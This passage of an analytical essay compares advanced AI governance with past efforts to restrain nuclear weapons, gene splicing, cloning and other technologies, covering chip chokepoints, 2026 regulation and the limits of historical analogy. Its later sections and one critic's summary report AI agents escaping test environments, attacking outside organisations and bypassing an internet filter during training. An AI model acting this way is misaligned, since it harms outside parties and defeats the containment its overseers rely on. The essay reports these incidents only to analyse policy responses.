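| International security | Arms races and deterrence | Closely matched competitors are especially dangerous |
| International institutions | The IAEA, the NPT and arms treaties | It may be easier to monitor chips than software |
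| Domestic safety | Reactor regulation and liability law | Developers should have to show that risks are below a set limit |

Hatz argues that the nuclear analogy can be useful even where nuclear technology and AI differ. It supplies ideas and vocabulary for describing competition between states. Stafford and colleagues, for instance, combined theories of arms races and patent races, and found that spending more on safety can increase the danger if it encourages a competitor to release an immature system sooner. The analogy also offers warnings about what will not work, and it makes bold proposals easier to discuss because serious people once proposed international ownership of uranium mines.

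Her defence works best for the vocabulary, since a theory can be useful wherever its assumptions hold. The warnings depend on a closer similarity between the past cases and AI than she allows. The failure of the Baruch Plan, for example, is a warning about AI only if the same causes are present again. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report shows that officials can take a bold proposal seriously, but governments never tried it, so nobody knows whether it would have worked.

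The review also cannot show how good the analogy is, because Hatz chose studies that set out to learn from nuclear history and so were likely to find lessons in it. Even so, many of the studies that discuss an IAEA for AI stress its limits, including the agency's trouble with enforcement, the speed of AI development and the large role of private companies. Several propose combining features of different bodies, including those for aviation and climate science. One study she cites, by Boudreaux and colleagues, argues that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. If that is right, copying the institution will achieve little until the United States and China see a shared interest in restraint.

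### Critics of the nuclear analogy

Most critics of the analogy say that AI is a different sort of technology. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, accept that nuclear controls succeeded but doubt that they can be copied. A country can run power stations without making bomb-grade uranium, so inspectors can treat that material as a sign of weapons work. AI offers no such sign, because a system that helps chemists find a drug may also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Klyman and Piliero would rather have governments agree on rules of behavior, as the American and Soviet navies did to prevent incidents at sea. They also cite a 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal commercial secrets through hacking. By 2018, however, American officials were saying that China had broken the pledge.

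Horowitz and Kahn (2025) give three reasons for their view in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. AI has uses in almost every industry, while the most important use of nuclear technology is the bomb. AI has no ingredient as easy to withhold as enriched uranium, and smugglers already get advanced chips into China. A single old atomic bomb changes a country's standing at once, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its quality. They prefer to extend existing bodies, such as those that set standards for aviation, telecommunications and medicines.

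Horowitz and Kahn are persuasive about AI in general, and inspecting every chatbot would make little sense. But Altman and his colleagues proposed an agency only for systems far beyond today's, and Horowitz and Kahn grant that superintelligence might give its maker a lasting advantage. If it did, having it would matter as much as having a nuclear bomb. They set this possibility aside because they consider superintelligence an ambiguous and unproven concept. So the two groups disagree more about whether such systems are coming than about nuclear history.

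Gibbons (2026) thinks some parts of the nuclear analogy are useful and others harmful (*The Manhattan Project Mindset*, War on the Rocks). An American president alone can order a nuclear launch, which worries many people, and the head of an AI company can release a model on similar personal authority. But voters choose presidents, and Congress can remove them. She also contrasts nuclear weapons, which armed forces guard closely, with AI products, which companies make money by spreading as widely as possible. Her main example, which has no parallel among warheads, is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents got out of a sealed test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face to complete a task.

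Gibbons is most critical of the phrase "Manhattan Project". A commission advising Congress recommended such a project for AI in 2024, and the next year the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". She recalls that Einstein came to regret signing the letter that warned Roosevelt about a German bomb. The German programme fell far behind, so the story is at least as strong an argument against racing as for it.

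The *Foreign Affairs* essay disputes the comparison's other premise, that nuclear controls worked. It attributes much of the restraint to American pressure and the cost of a bomb, and notes that China and France joined the NPT only in 1992. It also argues that luck played a large part in the absence of nuclear war, the point Digi24 chose as the headline for its Romanian account of the essay, *Norocul se poate epuiza* ("Luck can run out"). The role of luck is a more damaging objection than AI's different nature, because a better-designed agency might allow for the differences between chips and uranium but could not reproduce good luck. The essay adds that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima to turn fear into political action, and that the recent escapes from test environments are too remote from most people's lives to serve as one.

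Some critics propose different comparisons. *Today's AI Threat*, a commentary from Stanford's CISAC, likens AI to a nuclear winter, in which damage spreads unpredictably through connected systems, rather than to the sudden destruction of a nuclear war. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* looks to past attempts to control information technologies. These comparisons may well describe today's harms better, but they offer little precedent for successful containment, because nobody has had to govern a nuclear winter and information technologies have mostly spread.

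Politicians still look to nuclear arms control as a precedent. *The Nuclear Threat Is Roaring Back, Thanks to Donald Trump* (Rim Country Gazette, 2026) reports that Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, has called for an AI treaty with inspections, modelled on nuclear arms agreements. The column objects that this treats the nuclear danger as if it had ended well, when it is growing again. That objection is hard to dispute now that the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals has expired.

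In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, a podcast episode from October, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than designing international bodies, as it was with nuclear weapons. The order of events supports their argument, since Congress put American nuclear technology under government control in 1946, seventeen years before the first lasting treaty. But the same law cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets, and Britain, which had helped build the first bombs, went on to build its own.

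## Whether advanced AI meets the conditions under which past limits held

Past limits on technology are a guide to AI only if AI shares the features that made those limits hold. Researchers who have looked for these features mostly agree that people can restrict a technology when it is expensive to develop, hard to hide and in little demand. The most advanced AI is expensive to develop and, for now, hard to hide, but companies and governments want it very much.

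### When bans work

The Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, reviews attempts to restrict technologies ranging from margarine to nuclear weapons. He concludes that a ban can work when:

- the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, or its use is obvious
- few people want it
- a single body makes and enforces the decision

Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and secretly, or have strong reasons to want it. American limits on exporting encryption software failed in the 1990s because anyone could copy the code. A 2006 American law against online gambling worked better because it stopped banks and card companies from processing the payments. Determined gamblers found ways around it, but no large American market developed. Sandberg attributes the success of cloning bans to low demand, and adds that none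 of the bans he reviewed was completely effective.

He also discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture", which gives a reason to think every ban is temporary. It holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could give them. The conjecture sets no deadline, so a ban that lasted a century would not refute it. If the conjecture is right, a ban alone cannot contain a technology for as long as the danger lasts, but a century-long ban could still be worth having if people used the time to develop defences.

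Vermeer treats physical equipment and agreement about the danger as the most important conditions. If AI is dangerous, expensive and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor, he thinks a system like the nuclear one might work. If it is dangerous but cheap, he warns against aggressive controls and would rely more on shared norms, as the gene splicers did. He cites the encryption rules as a cautionary example because they led companies to build deliberately weak "export-grade" options into their products. Researchers were still finding security holes linked to that practice in 2023. Falling costs could make AI cheap, which would undermine controls designed for expensive AI.

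Powerful governments also have to be willing to give up the technology. In *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, Trager (2022) argues that the bans on chemical and biological weapons were easier to agree on because some powerful countries thought they had more effective weapons. By contrast, eight years of talks on autonomous weapons had produced almost no common ground by the end of 2021. He concludes that, in general, "arms control does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful".

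Korzekwa (2023) concludes in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* that social norms can restrain even a valuable technology. One case behind this conclusion is geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet. It might bring benefits worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much, yet opposition from scientists and activists has prevented most experiments. The taboo on studying it broke in 2006, when the prominent climate scientist Paul Crutzen published a paper about it, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. Korzekwa doubts that a taboo would work as well for AI, because so many people have already built careers on it.

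### The six cases and AI compared

The table applies these conditions to the six technologies and to AI. Many of the entries are rough judgements.

| | Chokepoint | Demand | Developers | Agreement on the danger | From alarm to enforceable rule | Could people survive a first failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textile machinery | None | High | Many firms | Low | Never, for the machines | Yes |
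| Automation | None | High | Many firms | Low | Never | Yes |
| Nuclear weapons | Enriched uranium and plutonium | High in some governments | A few governments | High | About 25 years | One bomb, yes; a full war, perhaps not |
| Nuclear power | Reactors and fuel | Moderate | Power companies and governments | Disputed | No delay: licences came first | Yes |
| Gene splicing | Skilled laboratories and public grants | Low in 1974, high soon after | A few laboratories, then thousands | High on the need for caution | 2 years | Probably |
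| Human cloning | Eggs, surrogates and skill | Very low | A few laboratories | High | 4 years | Yes, though perhaps not the child |
| Advanced AI | Chips and data centres, but not copied models | Very high | A few companies lead and many follow | Low | About 3.5 years, for fines | Disputed |

The delays depend on which events mark the start and the end.

| Start | Rule | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Richard Arkwright's patent on a water-powered spinning machine, 1769 | Act creating paid factory inspectors, 1833 | 64 years |
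| Hiroshima, August 1945 | Test ban in force, October 1963 | 18 years |
| Hiroshima, August 1945 | Non-Proliferation Treaty in force, March 1970 | 24 years 7 months |
| Berg's letter, July 1974 | American safety guidelines, July 1976 | 2 years |
| News of Dolly, February 1997 | European cloning protocol opened for signature, January 1998 | 11 months |
| News of Dolly, February 1997 | European cloning protocol in force, March 2001 | 4 years |
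| Open letter asking for a pause in AI, March 2023 | European Commission able to fine AI developers, August 2026 | 3 years 5 months |

The cloning protocol's eleven months are far shorter than the nuclear treaty's 25 years, but they run only until the protocol opened for signature. It took another three years to enter into force. Counting from 2014, when Elon Musk compared AI to nuclear weapons, would lengthen the delay for AI to twelve years.

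Governments and scientists acted fastest to limit cloning and gene splicing, where the rules required people to give up little. Nobody was selling clones in 1997 or spliced genes in 1974. AI companies already earn large revenues, so they are more like the textile mill owners, who also stood to lose from limits.

### Chips, data centres and copied models

AI's chokepoint is the hardware needed to train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. AI Impacts notes that at several stages of the supply chain, only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work. For example, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits on chips. Large data centres are also hard to hide. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, 2026) lists the biggest as having a power capacity of about 946 megawatts, roughly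 the output of a large nuclear reactor.

It is hard to tell what the chips inside a data centre are doing. Korzekwa notes that a data centre training an AI model may look much like one updating a search engine. Uranium plants posed a similar problem in 1946, and the Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed international ownership of them.

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, but not consistently. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since stopped H200 shipments to China. Chinese developers had also been renting restricted chips in overseas data centres, a loophole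 the Commerce Department addressed only on 16 November.

A week later the department put trade restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that its agents had investigated for suspected smuggling. Enforcement has been weak and political aims have changed, but the government chose to grant the approvals, so this record doesn't show that a determined government couldn't use the chokepoint.

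Controls on chips mainly limit who can train the next model. They do much less to contain a finished one, because its weights (the numbers it learned in training) are a file that anyone can copy. Uranium is easier to control because a country that has some cannot copy it. Some developers publish their models' weights, and nobody can recall these open-weight models once people have downloaded them. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months. The gap varies by measure and may have changed since, but if it is still close to that, a dangerous capability could become public within a year of first appearing.

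The chokepoint also weakens as training becomes more efficient. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that between 2012 and 2023 the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. On that trend:

computation needed after *t* months = computation needed today × (1/2)^(*t*/8)

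After five years, training a model would take about 1/181 of the original computation, so one that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 550 of the same chips in the same time. A company can fit that many in an ordinary building, so inspectors would have to watch far more places. AI Impacts replies that a long pause would slow these gains because money and talented people would leave the field. That seems right for the large laboratories, though everyone else could still use published methods.

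### Who wants AI

Investment is a rough measure of demand. Korzekwa put the world's annual funding for AI at around $100 billion in 2023. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that those four companies alone planned to spend $725 billion in 2026 on data centres and other long-term assets. Not all of that is for AI, and some of it may lose money, but no company ever invested anything close to that amount in human cloning.

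Korzekwa expects AI's value to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, so people who hold back on AI would be giving up more. AI companies can charge their users, whereas power companies that build reactors cannot charge for the cleaner air. Korzekwa's biggest reason to doubt that his cases show strong resistance to temptation is uncertainty about who could capture the value.

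### The rules of 2026

The European Union has the strongest rules now in force. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order a model off the European market. The Commission cannot stop a company from training a model elsewhere. According to National Law Review, a July amendment postponed the act's separate rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028.

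In the United States, most binding rules on frontier AI come from the states, as Tam, in *United States*, describes:

- **California:** since January 2026, large developers have had to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents.
- **New York:** the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires similar disclosures.
- **Illinois:** annual independent audits begin in 2028.

Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) argues that these laws together amount to a national standard for reporting incidents. Like the factory inspectors' reports of the 1830s, such reports could give legislators evidence for better laws. But they show the public how a company manages its risks without limiting what it may build.

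The federal government has relied on promises. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary commitments on controls and audits that could still influence what people regard as reasonable conduct. Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) reports that in October a federal task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility".

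On 3 December the companies agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These deadlines make the promises easier to check, but the companies still set many of their own standards.

Congress may go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals that would each create a regulator able to block dangerous models. One, the SAFE AI Act, would let that regulator limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of AI research. It would also put government evaluators inside the companies. The act is still a discussion draft. Its emergency powers to halt a model would begin almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take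 effect only after 18 months.

Governments have made less progress on international rules. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that when the two countries agreed to the dialogue in September, the White House said they would meet by November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they expected to exchange methods of testing models before release and had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Like Cold War crisis hotlines, this channel does not restrict what either country builds. *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

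### Eighteen months at the present speed

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR (2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and faster from 2024. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, estimated a doubling time of about four months, using METR's stricter measure of tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. If the trend continues, the growth during a delay is:

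growth = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

| Delay | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | Growth if doubling takes 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 11 months, from Dolly to a protocol ready to sign | 3 times | 7 times |
| 18 months, before most of the SAFE AI Act would apply | 6 times | 23 times |
| 2 years, from Berg's letter to the guidelines | 11 times | 64 times |

At the faster rate, a model that can now do two days' work would be able to do about nine working weeks' work by the time most of the SAFE AI Act applied. These figures are extrapolations, and METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. A model that can do longer tasks is also not necessarily more dangerous. Even so, a regulator would be applying the law to models very different from those that existed when it was written.

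Legislators can avoid part of this problem by letting a regulator change its standards without returning to Congress, as the SAFE AI Act would. Trager likewise wants permanent international bodies that could respond to new technologies without governments having to start new negotiations each time.

### Pauses after the break-ins

In March 2023 an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to pause training of the most powerful models for six months. Vermeer writes that even many of its signatories ignored it. He thinks a moratorium might fare better if an incident made people starkly aware of a catastrophic risk.

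Such a test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). OpenAI says it then paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August (OpenAI, 2026, *Path to Astra*). Anthropic says it stopped some outside tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks (Anthropic, 2026, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*).

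The September pause was broader. After an agent got around an internet filter during training, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and operation of its most capable models that involved tools. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that the agent had contacted an outside chatbot.

Vermeer was partly right, since incidents led AI companies to pause when the letter had not. But these pauses were weaker than the 1974 halt to gene splicing, which Berg and his colleagues asked every laboratory to join. Each AI company decided for itself what to pause and when to resume. Its competitors did not have to join, so any company that stopped for long risked falling behind.

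### Whether the break-ins work as a warning

Accidents have shaped policy for decades. Korzekwa notes that opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, though he isn't sure whether such accidents change people's minds or mainly give existing opponents a good example.

The AI incidents have affected companies and officials. Six companies signed the White House accord eleven weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, and the stronger bills followed within five months. Some state attorneys general have filed or are considering legal action under general consumer law over intrusions by AI agents, according to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). The incidents may not have caused all of this, since several states already had AI laws.

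The public shows less sign of an effect. Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll from November's congressional elections in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. But WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) lists the main worries as lost jobs, higher electricity bills and the safety of children using chatbots, and does not include escaped agents among them. A rule on data centres might satisfy voters who want cheaper electricity while doing nothing about dangerous models.

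The incidents are closest in scale to Three Mile Island, where the equipment failed badly but few people, if any, were hurt. That accident led to stricter rules within a few years, partly because a regulator already had legal authority over every American reactor. No American agency yet has such authority over frontier AI.

A larger AI accident might bring a stronger response, but not necessarily a well-aimed one. Korzekwa thinks Chernobyl was a good argument for safer reactors, yet much of the public took it as a reason to abolish nuclear power.

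### How little six cases can prove

The comparison covers only six past technologies. If each of the table's six conditions is either present or absent, there are 64 possible combinations, and six technologies can cover at most six of them. None of the six combines high demand, private developers, easy copying and possible global danger, as AI does, so their history cannot show how these features interact.

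Even if all six cases had ended in complete success and were a fair sample of dangerous technologies, both generous assumptions, the record would be compatible with failure more than a third of the time. If the chance of failure each time was *p*, the chance of six successes in a row would be (1 − *p*)^6, which is 5 per cent when *p* is about 39 per cent.

The six cases are also a biased sample. People remember them because they caused alarm or ended dramatically, while quietly abandoned technologies leave little trace. Survivor bias distorts the sample too, as it does the nuclear record. Wider searches have not gone far enough to correct this. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases its researchers have investigated and eleven they consider plausible but have not examined.

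Knowing the outcome also affects how people describe the causes. Demand for human cloning looks very low partly because nobody is known to have done it. If a clinic had produced a clone in 2005, a historian would probably have found plenty of demand among bereaved parents. Independent evidence, such as investment figures, reduces this problem for AI, but some of the older cases have no such figures.

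### The case for control and the case against

People who think AI is controllable can point out that a limit would need to cover only the few companies able to train frontier models and the few that supply their chips, not every computer. AI Impacts argues that preventing innovation is much easier than stopping an existing technology from spreading, because advanced research depends on clusters of skilled people, capital and stable institutions that do not easily move abroad. It counts only the United States and France as having developed nuclear weapons independently, out of about ten countries that have built them.

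On this view, a limit could work like the gambling law, by acting on a few large businesses that have too much to lose from breaking it. Sandberg's review supports this, since he finds that bans restrain research and commerce more than they restrain the technology itself. Governments would not need a global police state to enforce such a limit, and AI Impacts cites several technologies that ordinary institutions have held back for around 50 years. The events of 2026 also support this view, because companies that had kept going in 2023 stopped some of their work, and members of Congress proposed limits on the speed of development.

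The opposing case is that those 50-year pauses involved technologies that few companies could profit from, or that were hard to copy. AI is in strong demand, and its models are easy to copy. A given capability needs less and less hardware, so a limit that begins with a few companies would eventually have to cover thousands. The United States and China would both have to accept such a limit, while each fears losing the lead. A limit that fails occasionally may not be good enough. Korzekwa notes that two nuclear power stations carry roughly twice the risk of one, whereas a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world.

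Suppose each AI developer has a 1 per cent chance a year of causing an irreversible disaster, independently of the others. With three developers, the chance of going ten years without a disaster is 0.99^30, or about 74 per cent. With ten developers, it is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. The 1 per cent is invented, but for any fixed risk per developer, each additional developer lowers the chance of avoiding disaster.

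The first argument is most convincing about the next few years and the second about the decades after that, so they conflict less than they seem to. Governments could probably slow frontier AI now if the United States and China both wanted to. Containing it in later decades would mean keeping a known and much cheaper capability out of everyone's hands for as long as it remained dangerous, and none of the six cases is a clear example of anyone doing that.
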